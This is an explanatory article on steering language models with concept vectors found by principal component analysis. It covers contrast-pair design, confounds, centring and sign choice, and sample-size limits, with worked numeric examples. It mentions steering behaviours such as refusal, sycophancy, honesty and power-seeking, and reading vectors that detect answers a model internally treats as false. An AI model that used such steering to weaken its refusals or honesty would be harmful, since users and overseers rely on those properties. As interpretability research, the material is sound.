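# Steering language models with concept vectors from principal component analysis, and where the method fails

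## What a concept vector is and where the method came from

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that represents a property of text, such as honesty, gender or sentiment. To steer a model, researchers compute the vector from example texts and add it to those internal numbers while the model writes. A good vector strengthens or weakens the property in the output without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most, was one of the first tools for computing such vectors from many examples and is still common. It gives useful vectors for some properties, including social bias, but nearly useless ones for others.

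### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and sends the list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens, and another part works on each token separately.

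*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Here, an activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer, so a 50-token text in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations. Each list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

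A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 4,000 marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where distance, angle and direction work by the same arithmetic. Two properties of the residual stream make this geometry useful. First, each layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can add a vector too, and later layers receive it along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues note that what enters the stream stays there unless a layer removes it. Second, the individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space, together with the weights that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. It therefore makes more sense to look for a concept in a direction than in any single number in the list.

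### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, an older technology that gives every word one fixed vector. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly equal to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". If gendered pairs in general differ in this same way, there is a gender direction, and moving a word's vector along it changes the word's gender and little else.

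*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a later, larger one. For language models, the strong claim that every feature is a direction is false, because days of the week lie on a circle in some models, and numbers used in addition lie on a spiral. The weak claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as a feature that isn't a direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset.

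The result can depend on which feature researchers choose. In one example, researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on a direction in the activations, to a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes fitted to tell white stones from black reached 62–75% accuracy. The researchers then fitted probes to the same activations to tell "my stone" from "your stone", and accuracy rose to 99%.

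Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that researchers often conflate: that a concept can be read from a model's activations, and that the model uses the concept to produce its output. A probe supports only the first claim. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the related mathematical point that a vector for shifting activations and a vector for scoring them are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. So a direction that detects honesty won't necessarily produce it.

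### Principal component analysis

Suppose each text gave an activation of only two numbers, and four texts gave the points (9, 7), (1, 3), (4, 7) and (6, 3). Their average is (5, 5). The first step is to centre the points by subtracting this average from each, which leaves (4, 2), (−4, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). These form a cross around the origin, with one long arm and one short.

The first principal component is the direction of the line through the origin along which the points spread most widely. Here that is the long arm, which runs two steps to the right for every step up. The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, which on a flat sheet leaves only the short arm. With more dimensions, each new component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A component's explained variance is its share of the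 total variance. Here the squared distances along the long arm sum to 40 and those along the short arm to 10, so the first component explains 80% of the variance and the second 20%.

Principal component analysis uses no information about the content of the texts. If the activations varied most with the texts' length and less with their honesty, the first component would be a length direction. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which direction along it corresponds to honesty.

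### From word pairs to language models

The use of principal components to find a concept goes back at least to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They worked with a 300-dimensional word embedding trained on Google News, which produced the analogy in the title. To find a gender direction, they took ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and mother–father, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the principal components of the ten differences. The first component explained most of the variance. With only ten vectors, one component will always explain more variance than the others by chance, so they repeated the analysis on ten random vectors, averaging over 1,000 draws. For the random vectors, the explained variance decreased gradually from one component to the next, without the large drop after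 the first component that they found for the gender pairs.

Pooling ten word pairs, rather than using she minus he alone, makes the gender difference they share easier to separate from each pair's other differences. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested each pair separately on words that crowdworkers had listed as gendered by definition. She–he sorted 92% of them correctly, but Mary–John only 75%.

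The result depended on the researchers' choice of word pairs, though. The words in each pair differed in gender and little else, so gender varied more than anything else. The researchers were also editing fixed word vectors, removing the gender component from words such as "receptionist", without generating any text. A language model's activation at a given token depends on the whole passage up to that token, so far more can vary.

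In the years between, several groups tried to control generation by intervening on a model's activations. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from classifiers that guided activations (2020), through vectors found by numerical optimisation (2022), to the 2023 method of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt and added the difference back during generation. Later in 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues) applied principal component analysis to the problem and gave the field its name. It proposed a top-down approach to transparency that studies a network's representations directly, as some neuroscientists study patterns of activity across populations of cells, whereas much interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer a network neuron by neuron.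 It focused on properties that matter to safety, such as honesty and power-seeking.

Reading, one of the two halves of representation engineering, means finding where in a model's activations a concept is represented. Zou and colleagues ran pairs of inputs through the model, took the differences between the activations, and called the first principal component of those differences the reading vector. Typically 5 to 128 examples were enough. The score for a new text is the dot product of its activation and the reading vector. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, choosing the answer the model rated most probable was right 32% of the time, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. Choosing by the reading vector was right 57–61% of the time, depending on the examples used to compute it. They computed the vector from unlabelled data, but used a few labelled examples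 to pick the layer and to determine which end of the vector meant "true".

Control, the other half, means changing the activations along the vector to change the output. Zou and colleagues warned that methods that work for reading may not work for control. They also noted that the reading vector pushes every input the same way, a drawback unrelated to the use of principal components. Computing a new vector for each input, from two contrasting versions of that input, worked considerably better but took more computation. By 2025 the field was large enough for Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues to survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

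The main alternative to finding the first principal component of the differences is simply to average them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using large sets of multiple-choice questions. They paired each question with two answer letters, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite, and reported effects on seven behaviours, including refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They cite earlier work that found the average and the first principal component to be similar, and Siddique and colleagues also treat the two as nearly interchangeable.

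The two calculations differ, however, because the average requires labels showing which member of each pair is the positive one. Yao and colleagues add a subtler difference. Principal components depend on how one measures distance, and the average does not. Suppose we stretch the vertical axis threefold for the four centred points in the example. The old first component, stretched with the points, would rise 1.5 units for each unit across, but the first component recalculated from the stretched points rises more than three. An average difference would stretch with the points. Nothing in a language model makes the ordinary measure of distance the right one, so the "direction of greatest variance" depends partly on which measure we choose.

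### Broad properties and fine distinctions

A broad property, such as plant versus animal or stereotyped versus not, separates large groups of texts or words. A fine distinction separates close neighbours in meaning, such as warmth and empathy. Much of the evidence fits the claim that steering handles broad properties and misses fine distinctions. But "fine" has three senses in this literature, and a distinction that is fine in one sense is not always fine in the others.

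A distinction can be fine in the sense that it is low in a hierarchy of meaning. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) examined the principal components of word vectors for a small family tree of organisms. The first component was nearly the same for every word, and the second split animals from plants. The next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. Finer distinctions, such as daisy versus poppy, appeared in later components.

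A concept can also be fine-grained in the sense that it leaves only a faint trace in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a score for how well a concept can be read linearly from a model's activations. Across five models, this score had correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. The continent a place belongs to had a peak score of 0.70 and steered strongly. Parity, whether a number is odd or even, scored below 0.05 and hardly responded to steering, even though it is a broad distinction that divides the whole numbers in half. A faint trace is also not quite the same as a small gap between positive and negative examples. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that the size of this gap had practically no correlation with steering success over 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The paper describes the measure sometimes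 as a gap in activations and sometimes as a gap in trait scores, so this null result deserves only moderate weight.

The remaining sense concerns what the output must contain, which may be particular knowledge or particular wording. Bas and Novak's vectors, which were averages, did slightly better than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but far worse on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge of the person. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests control at three levels, from a general intent, such as expressing autonomy, through a manner of expressing it, to an exact wording, such as using the term "self-authored". The table gives the paper's personality results for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines the presence of the concept with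 fluency and obedience to the instruction.

| Method | General intent | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| First principal component | 1.48 | 0.06 |
| Average difference | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained by optimisation | 3.04 | 2.12 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.17 |

On general intent, the average difference scores twice as high as the principal component, so the choice of calculation matters a great deal. On exact wording, neither does better than leaving the model alone. The trained vector still gets a fair score there, so the failure is not a general limit on adding vectors. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which covered 150 concepts, also found that emoji use and punctuation style steered less well than more abstract concepts. Emoji use is a matter of surface form, not a subtle shade of meaning, so this is a separate problem from the one with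 warmth and empathy.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which its input vectors vary most. Wehner and colleagues observe that this need not be the shift from negative to positive examples. When does that direction match the intended concept? And where steering fails, would a better way of finding the direction have helped, or would any single fixed direction have failed too?

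## Choosing the contrast examples and recording the activations

The texts a researcher starts with strongly affect whether the direction of greatest variance matches the intended concept. Zou and colleagues call their procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans that record activity while a person performs a task. Its three steps are writing the inputs, recording the activations, and computing a direction from them by principal component analysis. Unwanted differences can enter in the first two steps.

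### Templates for concepts and functions

The procedure is different for concepts, which a model can recognise in a text (e.g. truthfulness or happiness), and functions, which a model performs (e.g. lying or seeking power).

Zou and colleagues place each example text in a template that names the concept. The template for truthfulness starts "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and stops mid-sentence at "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The next word would have to be something like "high" or "low", so the activation at that point should contain information about truthfulness. When they gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant situations without a template, the accuracy of the resulting vector fell sharply.

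For a function such as honesty, the method runs the same text under two opposite instructions. The user's message is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" in one run, and the same sentence with "a dishonest person" in the other. The model's reply is the same true statement in both runs. Because the replies match word for word, any difference between their activations comes from the instructions.

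This control depends on how well the two instructions isolate the concept. For power-seeking, one instruction described an "ambitious, power-seeking" person and the other a "docile, power-aversive" one, so the vector may partly represent ambition or docility. Automated tools carry the same risk. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) describes software that joins the words "Act as if you are extremely" to two opposite phrases, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", and usually combines them with 100–500 sentences. Every pair contains the same two phrases, so adding more sentences can't average out unintended effects of their wording.

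### Two contrast pairs

Sometimes the contrast is in the example texts themselves. Ideally, these are minimal pairs, in which the two texts differ only in the target concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used 100 such pairs per concept, including "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The pairs in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) are less closely matched. In its example for formality, one prompt is a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other is a request for a text to a friend about the quarter. The requested messages differ in formality, but also in medium, recipient and probably length.

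A contrast pair for gender bias might be:

- The nurse finished her shift and drove home.
- The nurse finished his shift and drove home.

The first sentence, with "her", fits a stereotype, and the second, with "his", goes against it. Only the pronoun changes, so subtracting the second activation from the first gives a difference in gender, not in bias. The usual fix is to add pairs such as "The mechanic finished his shift" and "The mechanic finished her shift", where the stereotyped sentence still comes first but the pronouns are swapped.

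Now take warmth and empathy. Suppose a friend has just failed an exam, and the two replies are:

- It's so good to hear from you. Come over for dinner tonight.
- You studied for months, so this must really hurt.

The first reply is cheerful and contains an invitation. The second is about the exam and contains a negative word and a guess about a feeling. Careful editing can remove some of these differences but not all, because an empathetic reply to bad news almost has to mention the news, and a warm one doesn't. No single word distinguishes the two replies the way the pronoun distinguishes the nurse sentences.

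A researcher could instead keep the reply the same and change only the instruction, from "Pretend you're a warm person" to "Pretend you're an empathetic person". But the two instructions call for much the same behaviour, so the difference the researcher wants to measure is probably small. Accidental differences between the words, such as the more clinical tone of "empathetic", would then make up a larger share of the difference in activations.

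### How imbalances enter the vector

Suppose the difference vectors for the nurse and mechanic pairs have only two coordinates, one for stereotype and one for pronoun. The nurse pair gives (1, 3) and the mechanic pair gives (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which has only a stereotype component.

Principal component analysis gives a different result because it depends on squared distances, which don't cancel. Measured from the origin, the squared distances sum to 2 along the stereotype axis and 18 along the pronoun axis, so the first principal component is the pronoun direction. Centring the differences first would make this worse, because subtracting (1, 0) would leave only the pronoun. Balancing the examples therefore removes the pronoun from an average, but not necessarily from a principal component. One remedy is to average each nurse difference with a mechanic difference first, then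 run the principal component analysis on the results, which are all close to (1, 0).

If the dataset contained only nurses, both methods would return (1, 3). Any other feature that always falls on the same side has the same effect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) list topic, style, formatting and length as differences that can survive the subtraction. They found that deliberately introducing a topic imbalance weakened steering.

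In multiple-choice contrast examples, the two answers differ in letter as well as behaviour, so if "A" always marks the desired behaviour, the vector will partly represent the letter "A". In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", marked the desired answer before averaging the activation differences. Across 40 datasets and two models, the effect of steering still often depended on the letter or word used. Steering worked better towards "B" on one dataset and towards "A" on another. Randomising the letters keeps them out of the average, but the vector may still have more effect on the model when one letter marks the desired answer than when the other does.

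Whole answers can cause the same trouble. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct problems in which a second statement either follows from the first ("entailment") or contradicts it. The model always chose entailment, even when "Alice is married to Bob" came before "Alice is married to Alice". They built a vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures, but these matched the answer labels almost perfectly. The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to contradiction problems. On entailment problems that the model already solved, it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to many of them. A vector from the first principal component cut it to 44.2%. The examples caused the problem, and changing the calculation didn't fix it.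 Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each label, swapping the labels in the templates, or removing the label directions from the vector.

Some confounds are harder to see in the text. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, computed the average difference in activations between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then removed that direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the model on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups that always offers an "unknown" option. On gender questions with too little information to answer, the model's answer rate (how often it chose something other than "unknown") fell from 61% to 36%. The contrast had evidently captured willingness to answer along with bias. Li and colleagues call the direction largely one of confidence, which seems too strong for gender. Dividing their bias score by the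 answer rate gives the net preference for stereotyped answers among those the model still gave, and this also fell, from about 0.13 to 0.02. In Llama-3.2-3B the answer rate barely changed in most categories, so the problem depends on the model.

A similar confound affects pairs of correct and incorrect answers. If a model usually gives the correct answer a higher probability, the difference in activations may reflect probability as well as correctness. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) subtracted the wrong answer's activation from the correct one's on different sets of questions. In a projection onto shared principal components, the vectors from questions where the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability pointed almost opposite to those from questions where it favored the correct answer. A dataset for truthfulness therefore needs both kinds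 of question. As with the pronouns, though, averaging over the mixture cancels the probability difference, but a principal component may still capture it.

### Which token to record

Every token has its own activation at each layer, so a researcher has to choose which activations to keep. Zou and colleagues considered those at the token that names the concept in the template, the last token of the template, and the tokens of the model's reply. They used the last token of the template by default for concepts. For functions, they recorded the activations at every token of the reply, because the instruction to lie or be honest applies throughout.

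The choice of token affects how easily irrelevant text can distort a reading. One test inserted a user's randomly chosen opinion about how truthful an answer was. When the reading came from the last token, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. When it came from "ful", in the middle of "truthfulness", accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. But a token from the concept's name isn't always safer, since in the 70-billion-parameter model accuracy fell by 12 points with "ness" and by 6 with the last token.

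Those results concern reading, but Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of choice for steering in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They used 20 targets: mentioning one of 11 ordinary things such as coffee or cats, adopting one of seven moods or styles, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. For heavy emoji use, for example, they could record activations from an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, from the same prompt plus an emoji-filled answer, or from the answer alone. They kept either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

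The table shows the share of outputs that another language model rated as expressing the target and still readable. The scores are averages over four or five ways of computing the vector, each at its best layers and steering strength.

| Source text | Tokens recorded | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 34% | 51% | 59% | 48% |
| Prompt only | Average | 16% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
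| Prompt and answer | Last | 6% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 23% | 53% | 52% | 43% |
| Answer only | Last | 8% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
| Answer only | Average | 12% | 19% | 28% | 20% |

Answers that visibly contained the target were the worst source of activations. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from just before the model produces the target, not from text that already contains it. They tested this on 16 tasks with short, definite answers, such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations recorded just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over a text that included it. Success rates on the original 20 targets rose further, to 39% for Llama, 64% for Qwen and 63% for Gemma, when the prompts combined an instruction with three worked examples and stopped just before the target.

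The general pattern is convincing, but the averages make the ranking look firmer than it is. For Gemma, the last token of the prompt and the average over prompt and answer tied at 83% when Ye and colleagues used the first principal component of the differences. The best source also varied with the target. With the same method, the last token of prompt and answer together gave 91% for mentioning things but only 3% for refusal. The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. A second, more lenient judge raised the answer-only averages from 12–28% to 59–69%, though they were still the weakest of the six sources it rescored. Ye and colleagues also note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion about source texts.

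If their account is right, vectors computed from answers work only because some activations within an answer also prepare the next part of it. For instance, an answer that has started angrily has to go on angrily. Ye and colleagues tested this by taking the first principal component of the differences recorded just before the target and removing that direction from the vectors averaged over prompt and answer. Steering success fell from 52% to 31% for Gemma, from 53% to 33% for Qwen and from 23% to 15% for Llama. For answer-only vectors, which were already weak, it fell by 3–7 points. So the two kinds of source share a useful direction. The test doesn't show that this direction represents being about to act, since removing any direction that carries the target would weaken steering. Success also stayed well above zero, so the component didn't contain everything useful.

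The choice of what to subtract also affects how well the vector works. An activation recorded just before the target also reflects the question and the opening words of the reply. Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same question and opening words without the instruction and worked examples, so the two inputs formed a minimal pair. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success rate of principal-component vectors from 77% to 86% for Gemma, from 65% to 77% for Qwen and from 48% to 59% for Llama.

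### Which layers, and how many examples

One run of the model produces activations at every layer, so researchers can record them all, compute a vector for each layer, and use a few labelled examples to choose a vector. The best layer depends on which token's activations are used. For judging happiness, Zou and colleagues got high accuracy from the word "happiness" in the middle layers, and from the last token in both middle and later layers. The layer that gives the best readings isn't necessarily the best one to steer.

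Zou and colleagues typically used 5 to 128 pairs. With so few points in a space of thousands of dimensions, accidental patterns are a danger. They report that a small fraction of their runs on question-answering tests could do much worse than average when the randomly sampled examples happened to share a superficial feature and the first principal component captured it.

No standard number of contrast pairs guarantees a reliable vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared average-difference vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Similarity generally rose with sample size, but faster for some behaviours than others, and the study chose to use 250 pairs. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so similarity had to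 approach 1 as they grew. The test therefore shows how many pairs a vector needs to become stable, but not whether it represents the right concept. If every pair has the same flaw, adding more makes the vector more stable without correcting the flaw.

Zou and colleagues also advise making the two members of a pair differ strongly in the target concept. For the concept of power, pairs of scenarios with a larger gap in power gave vectors that generalised better. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) argues that the number of pairs matters more than how strongly the members of each pair differ. As its datasets grew, steering improved even though the average difference between positive and negative activations shrank. But the experiment varied the number of pairs and not the contrast within them, so it is better evidence for large datasets than against strong contrasts.

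### The TruthfulQA reading test

For their best-known early result, Zou and colleagues computed truthfulness vectors from three small sets of questions and answers and tested them on TruthfulQA. The first set was 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions. The second was five examples written by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The third was the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a false answer added by the same model. To choose the layer and the sign of the vector, they used 25 further examples for the first set and five further examples for the second, and reused the six questions for the third.

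The table compares the vectors with two other ways of choosing an answer. Standard scoring picks the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. The other method has the model rate each answer's truthfulness in words, from "very low" to "very high". The figures are the percentage of questions each method got right with LLaMA-2-Chat at three sizes, counted in parameters.

| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Average |
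|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Rating in words | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| Vector from 50 science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| Vector from 5 model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| Vector from 6 sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

The three sets gave similar results even though their examples came from different sources, which suggests that the vectors captured more than the quirks of one dataset. But much of the gain over standard scoring came from asking about truthfulness, since ratings in words account for 15 of the 24–28 points gained on average. At 13 billion parameters, these ratings did slightly better than the vector from the science questions. The choice of layer also mattered. For the 13-billion-parameter model and the six sample questions, the best layer would have given 64.2%, ten points more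 than the layer Zou and colleagues selected.

They interpret the gap between the results from standard scoring and from the vectors as evidence that the models often gave answers they internally represented as false. The gap could also arise because standard scoring favors familiar wording, and therefore popular misconceptions.

This experiment tested reading rather than steering. When Zou and colleagues steered the models with vectors computed from general instructions and requests for truthful or untruthful answers, accuracy under standard scoring rose much less, from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

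## Computing the vector from principal components

After recording the activations, a researcher has one difference vector for each contrast pair and has to reduce them to a single direction, either by averaging them or by taking their first principal component. The principal component depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average difference before looking for the direction of greatest spread, and papers often leave this step unstated. On the same data, computing the component with and without the subtraction can give directions at right angles to each other.

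### What centring removes

Suppose there are n difference vectors, each equal to a positive activation minus a negative one, and let m be their average. For any direction w of length one, the dot product w·d measures how far a difference vector d extends along w. The average of its square over all the pairs has two parts:

average of (w·d)² = (w·m)² + variance of w·d

The first part is large if the pairs share a consistent shift along w, which is what a concept vector should capture. The second is large if the differences along w vary widely between pairs. Some of this variation arises because some pairs express the concept more strongly than others, and the rest comes from nuisance factors such as topic or length.

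Uncentred analysis measures distances from the origin, so it finds the w that makes the whole sum largest. This w is the top eigenvector of mmᵀ + S, the direction that the matrix stretches most. Here mmᵀ is the table of products of m's coordinates, and S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the differences. Centred analysis first subtracts m from every difference, which removes the mmᵀ term, so it finds the top eigenvector of S alone.

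Most software for principal component analysis automatically centres its input by subtracting the mean. This does no harm when the input mixes positive and negative activations, because the concept is then a difference within the mixture. But when every input is a positive activation minus a negative one, the mean is the concept's shift, and centring removes it. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, centring would reduce every input to zero.

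For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. Half the differences then run from dishonest to honest and half from honest to dishonest, so their average is close to zero and centring removes almost nothing. Reversing a difference d doesn't change its outer product, since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, so the matrix stays very close to mmᵀ + S.

For concepts such as truthfulness, the method by default pairs unlabelled texts at random. A difference is then as likely to run from true to false as from false to true, so the method doesn't need to alternate signs. But if half the texts are true, about half the pairs contain two true texts or two false ones, and these pairs contribute only nuisance variation. With the same nuisance variation in every pair, the matrix becomes ½mmᵀ + S, so the concept's part is half as large as it would be with labelled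 pairs. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, but that the method can do better when the two texts in a pair differ only in the target.

Centring each pair on its midpoint, the average of its two activations, also works. This leaves d/2 for the positive activation and −d/2 for the negative one, so the full set averages exactly zero. Its covariance matrix is (mmᵀ + S)/4, which has the same eigenvectors as mmᵀ + S. Pooling the activations without pairing them would add the covariance of the midpoints to this matrix. That term includes all the variation in subject matter between pairs, which could easily be larger than the variation due to the concept.

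Zou and colleagues also normalise each difference before the analysis. If this means scaling it to length one, it prevents a few pairs from dominating the result. Without this scaling, a pair whose activations are twice as far apart as another pair's counts four times as much, because principal component analysis uses squared distances.

### A strong concept and a weak one

Take four difference vectors with two coordinates each. The horizontal coordinate is the target concept and the vertical one is a nuisance, such as the length of the text:

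(4, 2), (4, −2), (2, −2), (2, 2)

Their average is (3, 0), so m points exactly along the concept. Around that average, the variance is 1 along the concept (horizontal) and 4 along the nuisance, text length (vertical). This makes S = diag(1, 4), a matrix with those two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without centring, the average squared distance from the origin is 9 + 1 = 10 along the concept and 4 along text length, so the first principal component is the concept. Centring removes the 9, which leaves 1 against 4, and the first component becomes text length.

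Reversing the second and fourth vectors gives (4, 2), (−4, 2), (2, −2) and (−2, −2). These average (0, 0), so centring doesn't change them. The average squared distances along the two axes are still 10 and 4, so the first component is again the concept direction.

Now weaken the concept by taking 2 off every horizontal coordinate:

(2, 2), (2, −2), (0, −2), (0, 2)

The average difference is (1, 0) and S is unchanged. Even without centring, the average squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 along the concept and 4 along the nuisance, so the first component is text length. Alternating signs or using midpoints doesn't help, because these methods only keep the mmᵀ term in the sum. The average difference still points exactly along the concept.

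In this example, the uncentred component points along the concept only if the average shift is longer than √3 (about 1.7), or √6 (about 2.4) with random pairing. In real data, the concept and the nuisance rarely lie exactly along separate axes, so the component usually turns gradually from the concept towards the nuisance as the concept weakens. If the shift is much larger than any nuisance variation, the component and the average shift point in nearly the same direction, which would explain why some researchers have found them interchangeable.

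The component fails on the weak concept because principal component analysis lets each difference vector have its own multiplier, positive or negative, while steering adds the same multiple of the vector to every text. The analysis finds the direction that best reconstructs the difference vectors with these separate multipliers. In the weak example, text length does this well, with multipliers of 2, −2, −2 and 2. But a direction isn't useful for steering if half the pairs go up along it and half go down, however much of the variance it explains.

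### Choosing the sign

PCA leaves the component's sign undetermined. Zou and colleagues project the training examples onto the component, compare the scores with the labels, and reverse the vector if the scores run opposite to the labels. EasySteer, a software framework by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), averages the projections of the positive and negative activations separately and reverses the vector if the positive average is lower.

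The difference between those two averages is w·m, so EasySteer's rule chooses the direction along the component that is closer to the average difference. Anyone with labels for every pair could use the average difference instead, so the component's practical advantage is that it may need only a few labelled pairs.

The rule is unreliable when the component has missed the concept. In the weak example, w·m is exactly zero, so neither end is closer to the average. With real activations, w·m would be a small number whose sign is close to random, but the software would still return a vector labelled, say, "more honest".

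### The definitions in EasySteer and Dialz

EasySteer offers two versions of the method. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint, so it keeps the average shift. "Diff PCA" applies principal component analysis to the positive-minus-negative differences. If it first subtracts the mean of those differences, as PCA ordinarily does, the two versions would return perpendicular vectors for the strong example above.

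Dialz, the toolkit by Siddique and colleagues, uses principal components by default and offers the average difference as an option. It defines its vector as the unit vector w that maximises ‖Xw‖², where the rows of X are the differences, all subtracted in the same order. As written, this formula does not centre the differences, so the average shift still contributes to the vector. But Dialz also describes the vector as the first principal component of the differences, and that description also fits the centred version that a standard library routine would return, so two programmers following it could get different vectors.

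Xu, Mei and colleagues compared principal components with average differences on TruthfulQA, computing the vectors from truthful and hallucinated answers. In multiple-choice tests, the single method their results list as "PCA" raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 50.6% to 62.7%, compared with 56.8% for the average difference. The average difference did slightly better in the other three comparisons. It led by 60.1% to 59.2% on multiple choice with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and by 0.6 and 1.6 points when the two models wrote their own answers.

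### How many pairs the component needs

The examples so far assumed that the average and the covariance were known. In practice, researchers estimate them from perhaps a hundred pairs in a space of thousands of dimensions. Each dimension adds a little random variation, which accumulates.

Statisticians have studied this problem with the spiked covariance model, in which the data vary more along one or a few directions and equally along all the others. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, analysed the case where the number of samples and the number of dimensions grow together. The standard formula appears in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), which credits it to Paul and others.

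To apply it to steering, suppose the n difference vectors have d dimensions and the same noise variance s² in every direction. Let r be |m|²/s², the squared length of the true average shift divided by the noise variance in a single direction, and let g be d/n. The first component, computed without losing the average, contains information about the concept only if r is greater than √g. Above that threshold, the squared cosine between the component and the true direction is

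(1 − g/r²) / (1 + g/r)

Below the threshold, the cosine tends to zero. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* describes the estimate there as "asymptotically orthogonal to the truth".

The average difference has no such threshold. Averaging n vectors leaves noise with a squared length of about s²d/n, so the average's squared cosine with the true direction is 1/(1 + g/r). The principal component's squared cosine is therefore the average's multiplied by (1 − g/r²). Under these assumptions, the average is always closer to the true direction, but its advantage shrinks as the concept gets stronger.

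For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations and 128 pairs, g is 32 and the threshold is about 5.7. The formulas give these cosines with the true direction:

| Ratio r | First principal component | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
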